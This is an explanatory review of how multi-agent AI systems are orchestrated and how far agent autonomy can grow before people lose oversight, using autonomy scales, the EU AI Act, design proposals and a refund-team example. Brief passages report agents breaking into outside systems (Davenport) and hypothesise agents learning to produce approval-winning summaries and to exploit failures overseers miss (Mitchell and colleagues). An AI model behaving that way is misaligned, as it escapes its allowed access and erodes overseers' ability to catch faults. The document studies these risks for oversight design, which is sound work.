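# AI-first and human-guided orchestration of multi-agent systems, and how far autonomy can grow before people lose oversight

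## What orchestration is and what human oversight requires

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as a web browser, a database or a payment system, to take actions towards a goal over several steps. A multi-agent system consists of several agents that work on related tasks and can affect one another. The orchestrator is the agent, program or person that divides the goal into tasks, assigns them and combines the results.

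In AI-first orchestration, agents decide and act by default, while people supervise, set strategy and handle exceptions. In human-guided orchestration, people set or approve the plan, and agents act within it. The choice affects human oversight, meaning a person's ability to know what agents are doing, judge it, and change or stop it in time. A supervisor lacks oversight in this sense if they can read every log but cannot halt a payment, or if they have a stop button but cannot tell when to press it.

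### Agents and the orchestration layer

The word "agent" has no standard definition. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, trace the inconsistency back to the 1970s and find it among the leading AI companies today. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's definition centres on language models that direct their own processes and tool use. Lassiter and Bent treat agency as a matter of degree along five dimensions: interaction with an environment, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and consistency over time. The confusion has practical consequences. In a study they cite by Shome and colleagues, some users misunderstood when they had to take over from an agent.

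A language model by itself responds to a prompt and keeps no memory of it. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of multi-agent systems, describes the loop that turns such a model into an agent. The agent receives an observation, retrieves relevant context from memory, reasons about both and drafts a plan of one or more steps. It then selects an action, executes it through a tool and stores the result in memory before the next round.

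Where several agents run such loops at once, an orchestration layer assigns the tasks, sets permissions, tracks progress and passes problems to people. Adimulam, Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *The Orchestration of Multi-Agent Systems*, a design paper from the company Skan AI, divide this layer by function:

- Planning and policy units turn an objective into ordered tasks and attach the rules that apply to them.
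- Execution and control units run the tasks, manage parallel work and send failures for repair.
- State and knowledge units hold checkpoints, logs and reference data.
- A quality component validates outputs before they enter the shared record.

In a worked example of loan underwriting, worker agents extract applicants' data and compute preliminary credit scores, service agents verify the data and rerun failed extractions, and support agents watch for delays and for drift in the risk model.

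Much of the correction in this design happens without a person. Errors are corrected at several speeds at once, which engineers would call multi-loop feedback. An agent fixes its own error within seconds, a service agent restores a failed workflow, and people revise the objective over days or weeks. A decision reaches a person only when an agent or the orchestrator escalates it, so whoever configures the orchestration layer largely decides what the human supervisor sees.

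### Centralised, distributed and hybrid arrangements

Qi and colleagues represent orchestration as a network, G = (A, E), where A is the set of agents and E is the set of communication links between them. Routing, the choice of which agent handles the next subtask, happens within this network. The survey distinguishes three arrangements by where the authority to decide lies.

In a centralised arrangement, one orchestrator gathers information from all the agents, decides what happens next and sends out instructions. This keeps planning consistent and routing simple, but the orchestrator can become a bottleneck as the team grows, and if it fails, the whole team may fail too.

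A distributed arrangement has no global coordinator. Agents pass work directly to one another, and each decides what to do based on its own capabilities and local context. In AgentNet, one of the systems in the survey, every agent has its own router and executor. Distributed teams scale more easily and keep running when one member drops out.

Hybrid arrangements set a central plan but leave agents some freedom within it. AgentOrchestra, for example, has a planning layer, a middle layer that manages tools and specialised agents, and a layer that carries out operations. The older systems ChatDev and MetaGPT get a similar effect by using fixed operating procedures to constrain agents that play the roles of a software team.

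Qi and colleagues compare the three on scalability, adaptability and control. The three also differ in how a person can supervise them. A central orchestrator gives the supervisor one place to monitor the system and intervene, but if it misreads an instruction, the error reaches every agent at once. In a distributed team, no component holds the whole plan, so the supervisor probably has to piece it together from the messages between agents.

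### A refund team with one supervisor

An online shop might handle refunds with one orchestrator, eight worker agents and one human supervisor. The orchestrator receives the requests and gives each to a worker, which reads the customer's message, looks up the order, applies the shop's rules, pays or refuses, and writes a reply. Workers also save notes on settled cases to a shared file that they consult later, so one worker's decision can affect how others decide later cases.

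The shop refunds returns "within 30 days". A customer wants to return a kettle ordered 33 days ago and delivered 27 days ago. The rule does not settle which date counts.

Suppose workers collect the order details and the supervisor decides each case. A person then sees the kettle question the first time it arises, and no money leaves the account without a human decision. However, the team can work only as fast as one person can read. Fan-out, the number of agents one person can keep usefully busy, may well be below eight here, which would leave some workers idle.

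Suppose instead that the supervisor approves plans. Every morning the orchestrator proposes to pay 140 requests, refuse 35 as out of time and check 12 for fraud, and the supervisor can change any of this. The kettle request is now among the 35, already labelled as out of time. A careful supervisor may open the case, but one who has waved through fifty such plans may not, because of approval fatigue. Approval fatigue means approving requests without real attention because there are too many of them.

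Finally, suppose the supervisor only sets policy by writing the rules, setting a limit above which refunds need a person's approval, and checking the totals each week. The orchestrator counts from the order date, a worker notes this in the shared file, and the other seven follow it. Every refusal matches the rule as the agents read it, and every automatic check passes. This is a silent defect, a fault that the visible checks do not reveal, and the supervisor may learn of it only from complaints. Telling the agents to escalate unclear cases would help only if one of them recognised that the rule was unclear.

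Orchestration is human-guided when a person directs cases or approves plans, and AI-first when the person only sets policy. The agents are the same in all three arrangements. Oversight is effective when it finds and corrects an actual fault, so a busier supervisor does not necessarily provide more of it. A supervisor who clicks through a plan each morning may catch no more faults than one who reads the weekly totals.

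### Scales of autonomy

An autonomy level states how much an agent may do without a person, usually by describing the role left to that person. The idea is much older than language models. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of remotely operated underwater vehicles, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) set out a ten-step scale for dividing work between an operator and a computer. At the lowest level, the person does everything except the execution, which is left to the computer. Midway, the computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves. At the highest level, the computer decides whether to act and whether to tell anyone.

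In 2000 Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens refined the scale by separating four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system can be highly automated at one stage and barely at another. Agents handling refunds, for example, might gather and analyse orders unsupervised while a person approves every payment. Sheridan remarked that year that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected. Critics object that a single scale assumes more automation always means less human control. Such scales are still used, most visibly in the car industry's levels of driving automation.

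*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes five levels, each named after the user's role. It varies only what the user does at each level, while the agent keeps the same model, tools and request, which is to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

At level 1 the user is an operator who plans the work, and the agent helps on demand, suggesting search queries or summarising a report. The agent may propose actions but executes them only after the user approves. At level 2 the user is a collaborator. The user and the agent both plan and carry out tasks, often in parallel, and they communicate more often than at any other level. Users can edit the plan directly, keep some tasks for themselves, change the agent's contributions and take over its work at any time.

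At level 3, the user is a consultant. The agent leads for long stretches and asks the user for expertise and preferences. The user can comment, pause the agent, and request changes to the plan or finished work, but may not be able to take control directly or edit the output freely.

At level 4 the user is an approver. The agent shows its plan but does not ask for comments. It turns to the user only when it is blocked, for instance by a failure or a missing password, or when an action is consequential enough to need approval. The user can specify beforehand which actions need approval and can reject the agent's proposals. Feng and colleagues warn that users may approve requests without properly reviewing them, and that agents may fail to recognise which actions are consequential.

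At level 5 the user is an observer who can read activity logs and whose only input is an emergency off-switch that ends all activity. Feng and colleagues accept that the risks may outweigh the benefits in most cases. They allow for exceptions, such as closed test environments and material so complex that human involvement would add errors.

Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever issues the initial request, which can be another AI. In the refund team, the workers' user is the orchestrator. Eight workers that ask the orchestrator before every payment would therefore count as agents of low autonomy, even if no person saw any of the payments. For human oversight, the level that matters is the autonomy of the whole team in relation to its supervisor.

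### Autonomy as a design choice

Developers choose an agent's level of autonomy, which is distinct from its capability, or what it can do well. Feng and colleagues point out that developers can require a highly capable agent to consult its user before each action, yet let a weak one run alone on a simple, well-bounded task. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to form and carry out an intention, which depends partly on the agent's tools. An agent that can only call a calculator has little agency, but it has high autonomy if it works through calculations in the background all day.

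Their proposal for measuring autonomy again blurs the distinction between how much help an agent needs and how much freedom its developers give it. In their "assisted evaluation", an agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it misses a chosen success rate, the testers add approvals, then consultation, then closer collaboration, until it passes. The least involvement it needs to pass determines its autonomy level. But a poor agent would fail the first round and receive a low level even if its developers let it run unsupervised. Developers may also give a capable agent less freedom than its level suggests.

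### Setting objectives, resolving ambiguity and intervening

Human oversight involves three tasks, and a person can lose them at different points. Setting objectives means deciding what the agents should achieve and under which constraints. Resolving ambiguity means deciding what an instruction means when it can be read in more than one way. Intervening means changing or stopping work in progress. The table applies these tasks to Feng and colleagues' levels.

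| User's role | Setting objectives | Resolving ambiguity | Intervening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Makes the request and plans the work | Settles questions while doing the work | Agent acts only when invoked or approved |
| Collaborator | Makes the request and edits the plan | Settles them in frequent exchange with the agent | Can take over at any time |
| Consultant | Makes the request and asks for changes to the plan | Answers when the agent asks, and can comment | Can pause the agent and request changes |
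| Approver | Makes the request and names actions that need approval | Only where the agent raises a blocker or seeks confirmation | Can reject a proposed action |
| Observer | Makes the request | Not at all | Can shut everything down |

As autonomy grows, people keep the ability to set objectives longest, if only through an initial request. An observer who wants to revise the objective has to stop the agent and start again. People lose the ability to resolve ambiguity earlier and less visibly, because from level 3 upwards it depends increasingly on the agent noticing that there is something to ask. They can intervene at every level, but less precisely at higher ones. In the refund team, an off-switch would halt hundreds of correct refunds to stop one misreading of "30 days".

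*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026), a scoring method from the Responsible AI Institute, uses the common term "human in the loop" when every action requires a person, and "human on the loop" when the agent acts and a person can intervene. A third arrangement has no real-time oversight. For example, a supervisor who approves every payment is in the loop, while one who watches payments on a live screen and can block them is on the loop. A supervisor who only reads weekly totals has no real-time oversight. Approving a plan each morning doesn't fit this scheme well, because a person decides once and many actions follow.

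Liu and colleagues score an agent's risk on twelve dimensions, one of which is autonomy. Either Level 5 autonomy or the authority to execute full transactions is enough to place an agent in their highest risk tier, and a multi-agent system takes the highest tier of any of its agents. A team of refund agents with that authority would therefore rank as high-risk even if a person approved every case.

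### What the EU AI Act requires of oversight

The European Union's AI Act turns some of these abilities into legal requirements for high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* text, consolidated as at 27 July 2026, providers must supply such a system in a form that enables its human overseers, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand its capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, so as to detect anomalies and unexpected performance;
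- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or halt it in a safe state through a stop button or similar procedure.

The measures must match the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the context of use. The provider may build them into the system or identify measures for the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) to put in place. For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions in areas such as law enforcement and border control.

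The list is strongest on intervention. It gives the overseer no say in the system's objectives and addresses ambiguity in the output more than in the instructions. A level 5 agent might satisfy the clause on stopping but still fall short on overriding or reversing, particularly if its actions cannot be undone. The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticizes the clause on automation bias, finding that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. In a refund team, for example, the shop controls the length of the approval queue, which is part of that context.

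Article 14 does not yet apply. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* records final approval of a delay on 29 June 2026. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the high-risk requirements take effect on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and on 2 August 2028 for systems covered through the product legislation in Annex I. The legislators cite late technical standards and national preparations. High-risk systems already on the market by the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

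Liu and colleagues argue that the Act fails to consider agentic AI because it predates the spread of agents. The amending regulation now mentions "Agentic AI", but only in a list of technology codes for the bodies that assess conformity. Whether a team of agents falls under Article 14 depends on its use. A team that underwrites loans probably would, since Annex III covers assessments of people's creditworthiness. An ordinary refund team probably would not, in which case the shop could choose how much its supervisor can see and stop.

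## The proposals and the arguments for who should lead

A company that is legally free to choose between AI-first and human-guided orchestration must base its choice mostly on arguments. The main proposals are position papers, design papers and essays. They draw on earlier automation, organisation theory and a few prominent cases, and hardly any of them test the arrangement they recommend.

### The case for letting agents lead

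*Reversing the Paradigm* (Spera and Agrawal, 2025) is the fullest statement of the AI-first position. Spera and Agrawal both work at Minerva CQ, which sells AI software to contact centres. In the AI-first systems they describe, agents are "the primary operational entities" and people provide supervision, strategy and ethical guidance.

Spera and Agrawal accept that keeping people in charge preserves control, builds trust and makes it easier to say who is responsible. But they object that people become a bottleneck. Every decision that waits for a person adds delay, and a supervisor following several agents at once may suffer cognitive overload.

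Their positive case rests on speed, scale and cost. Agents can trade, detect fraud or reroute deliveries around the clock, and faster than people can read the data. Once a company has paid to develop and install a system, each additional case costs little, so the workload can grow without a matching increase in staff. Spera and Agrawal conclude that AI should lead where it surpasses people in processing speed, in combining different kinds of input and in working for long periods "without fatigue or bias". They later warn that models trained on skewed data can entrench discrimination, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that AI works without bias.

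The cost argument should also include the losses from faults that reviewers would have caught. Skipping human review of a case saves c, the cost of the reviewer's time, but gives up the chance p of catching a fault that would cost L. Letting agents decide alone therefore saves money only if c > pL. Suppose reviewing a refund costs £0.80 and reviewers catch a £40 fault in one case out of a hundred. The expected loss without review is £0.40, so the shop gains by skipping it. If the fault costs £400, the expected loss is £4 and reviewing saves money. However, p can be low either because faults are rare or because reviewers have stopped reading, and a shop that counts only the faults its reviewers catch cannot tell which.

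As safeguards, Spera and Agrawal propose traceable decision logs, formal verification of the system's behaviour, and simulations in which supervisors can examine actions before agents take them. Escalation rules and "well-calibrated intervention thresholds" would direct people's attention to the right cases, and decisions would fall back to a person or a fixed rule if outcomes breached a fairness limit. Calibrating those thresholds is most of the difficulty, and they offer no method for it. They do acknowledge what happens when calibration fails, noting that automated trading, one of their examples of AI-first operation, has produced flash crashes as well as improving market liquidity.

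The only figures in Spera and Agrawal's case come from their own company's product, which listens to live calls and suggests prompts and information to staff. Contact centres that use it reported 20–40% shorter handling times, 10–20% more problems solved on the first call, and 10–15% higher customer satisfaction. Spera and Agrawal do not give the number of centres, the period or a comparison group. More importantly, as they point out, the staff keep the lead and can override any suggestion. At most, the figures support the claim that AI helps people who are in charge. They cannot show what would happen if the AI took the calls and people supervised. One row in the table even supports the existing arrangement, because the accuracy of the suggestions rose from 85–90% to over 95% through feedback that probably came from the staff.

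Spera and Agrawal's roadmap, written in June 2025, is cautious. In the first two years, companies would build prototypes in low-risk areas such as IT operations. In years three to five, they would retrain staff as supervisors and introduce real-time monitoring. They would coordinate many agents in years five to ten, under "federated supervision", in which local teams oversee their own agents and a central body keeps the rules consistent. But by September 2026, OpenAI had used about 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, well before Spera and Agrawal expected companies to have trained their supervisors.

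That result led Ethan Mollick, who teaches and studies management, to give up his view that people would have to organise agents much as managers organise staff. In *The Dot and the Swarm*, Mollick (2026) describes organising work as another case of the "Bitter Lesson", the repeated finding that more computing power and better machine learning overtake hand-built rules. OpenAI set the goals, divided the agents into a few groups and redirected them once. The agents arranged the rest in about 2.7 million messages over 88 hours, far more than any manager could have sorted through. Mollick also ran a small trial, in which he asked OpenAI's Codex for article ideas and it started three agents. When he sketched three teams in a few sentences, it started thirteen.

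Mollick's examples are good evidence that people no longer need to design the division of labour, but they provide much less evidence about oversight. A mathematics problem is stated precisely, and experts can check a proof without knowing how the agents organised themselves to find it. Refund decisions are harder to check because the policy can be vague and a wrong refusal looks much like a correct one.

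### Feedback at several speeds

Spera and Agrawal ask whether agents or people should lead, while Tallam (2025), in *From Autonomous Agents to Integrated Systems, A New Paradigm*, focuses more on how to connect them. The central claim of Tallam's proposal, Orchestrated Distributed Intelligence, is that the value of agents lies in the network that joins them to one another and to human work, rather than in any single agent. Companies would move from systems that store records to automation of fixed rules, then to agents that make decisions, and finally to "systems of action", in which an orchestration layer brings agents and human decision-makers together.

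Two terms do most of the work in this design. "Cognitive density" means the processing power, data throughput and contextual understanding built into a system. Tallam gives it no unit or formula, so there is no way yet to say whether one team of agents has more of it than another. "Multi-loop flow" is Tallam's name for multi-loop feedback, in which fast corrections sit inside slower ones. This idea is easier to apply. In the refund team, the loops might look like this:

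| Time | What prompts a correction | Who can change what |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds | An order number returns no match | The worker can repeat the search or redraft its reply |
| Minutes to hours | A worker stalls or a payment fails | The orchestrator can reassign the case, rerun the step or hold the payment |
| Days | A worker escalates a case or a customer complains | The supervisor can reverse the decision and correct the shared notes |
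| Weeks | Complaints form a pattern or the totals look odd | The supervisor can rewrite the refund rule or lower the limit for human approval |
| Months | Sales or customer numbers fall | The shop's owners can change the objective and the agents' permissions |

If the shop meant 30 days from delivery but the agents count from the order date, the two fastest loops will not reveal the mistake. They could even make it worse, because if one worker counted from delivery, the orchestrator might treat its answer as an error and have the case redone. Only the supervisor or the owners can correct what "30 days" means, once a complaint reaches them. If the mistake causes five refusals a day, the shop wrongly turns away 35 customers before a weekly correction and about 150 before a monthly one.

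Fast feedback makes a team more consistent without improving its target. Tallam expects rapid adjustments and slower strategic ones to complement each other, but this depends on people receiving the right information for the slower ones.

Several of Tallam's stronger claims are untested. One is that an orchestrated system "vastly exceeds the sum of its parts". Another is a 25% gain in operational efficiency at a manufacturer, which Tallam does not name and introduces with the word "consider". The source cited for that figure is a 2018 *Harvard Business Review* article, which predates agents built on language models. Tallam leaves it to future research to develop measures of decision accuracy, resilience and human–AI collaboration, run pilot studies and compare organisations.

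### Two ways to keep people in the lead

A person can also lead a team of agents without directing each one. In *OrchVis*, Zhou (2025) presents a design in which the human "should take the lead" at a strategic level, above an orchestrator that manages the other agents. Research on robot swarms suggests that the effort of directing groups of machines grows at least in proportion to the number of groups, so a person who commands every agent directly soon runs out of time.

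OrchVis separates goals from tasks. A goal describes a result, such as a confirmed flight from Atlanta to San Francisco for under $400, and a task is a sequence of actions that might achieve it. Before work begins, the orchestrator turns the user's request into a hierarchy of goals, each with conditions that a program can check. The user can edit the goals and constraints. The orchestrator then assigns work to agents based on their tools and past performance, and it hides these assignments unless the user asks to see them.

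During the work, a verifier checks the results against the agreed conditions and calculates a satisfaction score:

S = (hard constraints met / all hard constraints) + λ × (soft constraints met / all soft constraints)

Hard constraints are requirements, soft constraints are preferences, and λ sets how much the preferences count. If the flight lands too late for an evening show, the system flags the conflict, proposes repairs, and pauses only the affected part of the plan while the user chooses.

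A trip that misses a requirement can score higher than one that meets them all. With λ at 0.5, a trip that meets three of four requirements and every preference scores 1.25, while one that meets all four requirements but no preferences scores 1. The verifier reports separately whether the goal has been achieved, and the supervisor would have to look at that first.

For the refund team, the most useful step would be agreeing on the goals at the start. If the orchestrator wrote "within 30 days of the order date", the supervisor could correct it before any customer received a refusal, but if it only repeated "within 30 days", the ambiguity would remain. Zhou has not yet run a user study, so whether people notice such details in practice is unknown.

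Tom Davenport, co-author of a book on AI agents and of the 2018 article that Tallam cites, doubts that any interface can make large teams of agents manageable. Davenport (2026) argues in *It's the Agents, Stupid!* that agents need a human in the loop and that this is possible only for a small group of agents, "perhaps fewer than ten". He thinks neither one person nor a group of people could keep track of what more agents than that are doing, so he would outlaw large swarms. His main evidence is a series of incidents in 2026 in which agents run by OpenAI broke into outside systems.

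Davenport's dispute is partly about who should monitor the agents. He quotes Google DeepMind researchers who draw on the economist Elinor Ostrom's work on shared resources and call ease of monitoring the most critical factor in common governance. They expect agents to monitor one another but admit that nobody has yet worked out how. Davenport agrees that monitoring is important but wants people to do it.

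He offers no measurement to support the figure of ten, and a limit based only on the number of agents would be crude. Eight agents with access to a company's bank account may be more dangerous than a thousand that search for proofs on an isolated computer. However, a regulator can count agents more easily than it can judge the quality of supervision, which gives the limit one practical advantage over subtler rules.

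### Matching oversight to the task

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind take a position between these camps in *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026). They draw on contingency theory, the view in organisation studies that no single structure suits every situation, and conclude that the amount of human involvement should vary with the task.

Three properties of a subtask matter most for oversight: how much harm a failure would cause (criticality), how easily someone can check the result (verifiability), and how far the effects can be undone (reversibility). If a reversible subtask fails, the system may give it to another agent, but if an irreversible and highly critical one fails, the system must stop the work or call a person. Agents can hold standing permission for routine work, while for high-stakes work they receive access only for the duration of the task and, where appropriate,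 only after a person approves. An agent that delegates part of its work can pass on only the permissions that part requires.

Tomašev and colleagues also want agents to divide work until every piece has a checkable result, an approach they call contract-first decomposition. It would catch many ordinary errors, but it could favour whichever reading of an instruction is easiest to verify. For example, a program can easily confirm that 33 days have passed since an order, but not that the shop meant to count from the order date.

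For such cases, Tomašev and colleagues use the "zone of indifference", a term from organisation theory for the range of instructions that people carry out without scrutiny. Agents have such a zone too, since they generally comply with any request that does not trigger a safety rule. In a long chain of agents, a slight misunderstanding can pass from one to the next unquestioned. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want agents to recognise when a permitted request is ambiguous enough to need a person's answer, which works only if agents can do so reliably.

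Classifying tasks raises the same difficulty, because someone has to decide that a task is critical or irreversible before the stricter rules apply. Tomašev and colleagues list sending an external email among irreversible actions, which would include emailing a refusal to a customer. But in the kettle case the amount is small and the shop can still pay later, so the task would probably count as routine and go through without a person reviewing it.

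Tomašev and colleagues propose that, at certain points in a chain of delegation, an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down or halt and obtain fresh authority from the person at the top. In practice, a company or insurer would have to back any agent that accepted liability. The rule is meant to keep someone accountable when the person who gave the instruction is many steps away from the agent that carries it out. They also warn of a "moral crumple zone", the researcher Madeleine Elish's term for an arrangement in which a person has no real control over a system but takes the blame when it fails. To keep human control real, they propose that the system require a justification or a manual step when uncertainty is high, and let routine work through so that overseers do not tire of the requests.

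### Agents that answer to different owners

The agents discussed so far all belong to one organisation. *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (Bariach and Law, 2026) considers agents that belong to different ones. It imagines a hundred fishing boats that receive a radio warning about whales. Ninety turn back, while ten continue and return with a full catch. The captains who heeded the warning lose a day's income, and fewer of them may turn back next time.

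Agents could face the same pressure. A company may train its agents to be careful and then lose business to competitors whose agents are less careful. Bariach and Law add that well-behaved agents may not behave well as a group, because the group's behaviour depends on how they interact. They want developers and governments to invest as much in the conditions and incentives of the shared environment as in the behaviour of individual models.

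This affects the choice of who leads, because a supervisor has authority only over their own team. Mollick expects personal agents to start bargaining with companies' customer service on a large scale, so the refund team may soon deal mainly with other agents. A shop that insists on human approval would then respond more slowly than its competitors. Tomašev and colleagues foresee the same pressure in markets where agents compete on price and speed. They propose "safety floors", which are checks that no participant could skip to save money, for certain kinds of task such as financial transactions.

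Someone would have to enforce such rules. Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, expects a few platforms to govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between platforms. He would prefer several institutions with different powers, as in existing markets. He judges any arrangement by whether a person harmed by an outcome many agents produced together can reach someone with the authority to put it right. If a customer's agent and the shop's agent both misread "30 days", the customer might have no such person to turn to, even if each side had a diligent supervisor.

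### How oversight can weaken the overseer

All these proposals leave the difficult cases to people, and most assume that people will be able to handle them. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) challenge that assumption in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They start from the "irony of automation", which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. As an automated system takes over more of the work, its operators lose practice and stop following the details. But they still have to step in when the system fails, which is when they most need the skill and awareness they have lost.

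Mitchell and colleagues apply this to agents and summarise the result as "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces plans, tool calls and intermediate results faster than a user can read them. The user also has their own work to do, so they begin to rely on shortcuts, such as trusting a fluent explanation or assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests. Since most requests are harmless, the shortcuts usually work, and approval becomes a habit. Over time, the user gets less practice in the underlying task and becomes less able to recognise a fault.

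They then describe a feedback loop that could also damage the agents. Developers often use human approval to train or evaluate their systems. If tired users approve confident summaries without checking them, training may reward agents for writing such summaries. The agents then produce plans that are easier to skim, users examine them less, and the next round of approvals is even less reliable. A system could also learn which failures people tend to miss. All of this could happen without any developer intending it if training rewards approval when the aim is work that someone has properly examined.

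Mitchell and colleagues support one part of their argument with decades of research on automation and newer studies of people who rely on generative AI, though some of this evidence is only indirectly relevant. For example, they cite initial findings of reduced brain connectivity in people who used language models to write essays, which is a different activity from supervising agents. The other part, the training loop, is a hypothesis about how known effects might combine, and they call it a "potential" loop.

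Their remedies fall into six groups:

- Strategic friction makes people think before they approve. For example, overseers may have to record their own judgement before they see the agent's recommendation.
- Decision design saves attention for decisions that need it. Developers specify what agents may do alone, group related actions into one review and let programs check whatever requires no judgement.
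- Behavioural monitoring tests the oversight itself. If review times fall while the approval rate stays the same, attention may be fading. Planted errors, known as canaries, show whether the overseer still catches faults.
- Training and exercises keep skills alive, partly by having people regularly do the underlying work without AI.
- Breaks, rotation and shifts limit fatigue.
- Role design gives oversight to people who know the subject, do not benefit from approving the work and have no targets for the volume of output.

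Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring overseers is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could misuse the data. People may also dislike systems that make them think harder. Most of the remedies also take up human time, which AI-first orchestration is supposed to save. Tomašev and colleagues still suggest giving people certain tasks that agents could do more efficiently, to preserve experts' skills and let junior staff learn from simple work.

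One of the three objections that Mitchell and colleagues answer is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to assess, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as a plan unfolds. They also think agents are improving too quickly for people to catch up. The first argument is strong, but the second is less certain because better agents might make fewer of the mistakes that overseers have to catch.

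Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with another objection, that poor tools cause the problem and that clearer explanations and fuller logs would solve it. Several of their remedies are tools. But an explanation helps only people who examine it, and it can give others unjustified confidence. An interface also can't shorten a shift or remove a target that rewards quick approvals.

The most far-reaching objection is that better-aligned AI will make human oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has shown this, while laws and safety frameworks require oversight now. Agents also serve people whose needs conflict, so some failures will remain. If alignment depends on human ratings, it inherits the raters' weaknesses. This last point applies mainly to systems trained on user approval. Where a program can check the result, as with many mathematical proofs, developers can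 train agents without human ratings.

### Who decides by default, and what brings a person in

The two camps agree on more than their slogans suggest. None of these proposals would require a person to approve every step or let agents choose their own ultimate objectives. Spera and Agrawal insist that "AI-first does not mean AI-only", while Mitchell and colleagues would let agents act alone within set limits. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) reports a similar argument by the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, that high automation can coexist with high human control. For example, a shop could automate every payment and still let its supervisor reopen any case.

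Spera and Agrawal start from the fact that people cannot attend closely to everything agents do, and conclude that people should leave routine decisions to agents and concentrate on the exceptions. Mitchell and colleagues start from the same fact but reply that people who no longer handle routine decisions become worse at judging exceptions. Both may be right, in which case a company has to choose how much speed to give up to keep its supervisors competent.

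The choice of who should lead is clearer when autonomy is divided into separate powers. *An Autonomy-Aware Metamodel for Human-AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (Hasan, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four: carrying out a task, dividing it into smaller ones, starting new tasks and changing how the team works together. It defines five levels of autonomy, and an agent's level depends on the task, the context and how the team collaborates. At the third level, agents carry out assigned tasks within set boundaries. At the fourth, they can also divide work and start subtasks, but people must approve critical decisions. At the fifth, they can reorganise the team while people oversee them.

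An agent's formal authority may not match its actual influence. A refund agent that writes "count from the order date" in the shared file in effect changes how the whole team works, even if its permissions cover only individual refunds.

For each power, then, a company has to settle what happens if no person does anything, and what causes a person to become involved. The proposals differ mainly on these two points. Tallam leaves both open, and the others answer roughly as follows:

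| Proposal | If no person acts | What brings a person in |
|---|---|---|
| Spera and Agrawal | Agents proceed | An alert or escalation rule |
| Mollick | Agents proceed and organise themselves | A need to set or change the goal |
| Zhou | Work waits until the user agrees the goals, then proceeds | Agreement on goals, then any conflict the verifier flags |
| Tomašev and colleagues | Routine work proceeds, and high-stakes work may wait | High stakes, irreversibility or uncertainty |
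| Mitchell and colleagues | Agents proceed within limits, and consequential actions wait | Consequential actions, audits and planted errors |
| Davenport | A small team works under human watch | Continuous monitoring |

What triggers human review matters most when a fault is silent. Escalation works only if an agent notices the ambiguity, and a rule based on stakes probably won't flag a case about a kettle. A random audit can catch the fault even if no agent notices it and the stakes are low. Suppose the team refuses 35 requests a day as out of time, and five of those refusals depend on the date. A supervisor who reads three randomly chosen refusals a day has a 38% chance of seeing at least one of the five each day and a 96% chance within a week. Seeing one is enough only if the supervisor still knows the shop's policy and customers well enough to recognise that the refusal is wrong.

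## Models of how many agents one person can oversee

Auditing three refusals a day takes little time, but a supervisor who also answers questions, checks plans and repairs faults for a growing team will eventually run out of hours. Robotics researchers have modelled this limit, which they call fan-out, for about two decades.

### Deriving fan-out

In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich consider what happens when a person stops attending to a robot. Their example is a simple robot that travels in a set compass direction until it meets a tree or a rock, then stops and waits. Averaged over many trips, its effectiveness falls with the time since its last instruction. Neglect time (NT) is how long the robot stays above an acceptable level of effectiveness without help. Interaction time (IT) is how long a person needs to bring it back up to standard.

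Each robot therefore takes up a fraction IT / (IT + NT) of the person's time. Dividing the whole of that time by this fraction gives the fan-out, N:

N = (NT + IT) / IT = NT / IT + 1

Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, reach the same formula by counting. If a person can fit three interactions into the time one robot runs alone, they can manage that robot and three others, so N is 4. The same reasoning applies to teams of different kinds of robots, where each robot must be able to run alone long enough for the person to attend to all the others.

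The formula applies directly to AI agents. If a coding agent works well for 45 minutes and a person needs 10 minutes to review the result and give the next instruction, N is 45/10 + 1 = 5.5, or five agents in practice. Five agents would keep the supervisor busy for 50 of every 55 minutes, which is probably too much. Earlier studies found that operators' performance drops markedly when they are busy more than 70% of the time, and staying below that would leave room for only three agents.

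Crandall and colleagues point out that neglect time is also longer when the supervisor accepts a lower level of performance. A company can therefore raise its fan-out without improving its agents, by tolerating worse work between checks.

Interaction time, like neglect time, varies. Olsen and Goodrich divide it into four parts: choosing which robot to help, regaining the context, planning what to do and expressing the plan as an instruction. The first two take longer as the number of robots grows, and Olsen and Goodrich think that regaining context probably limits fan-out the most, however capable the robots are. Someone who returns to a coding agent after spending an hour on four others has to work out what it was doing before they can judge how well it did.

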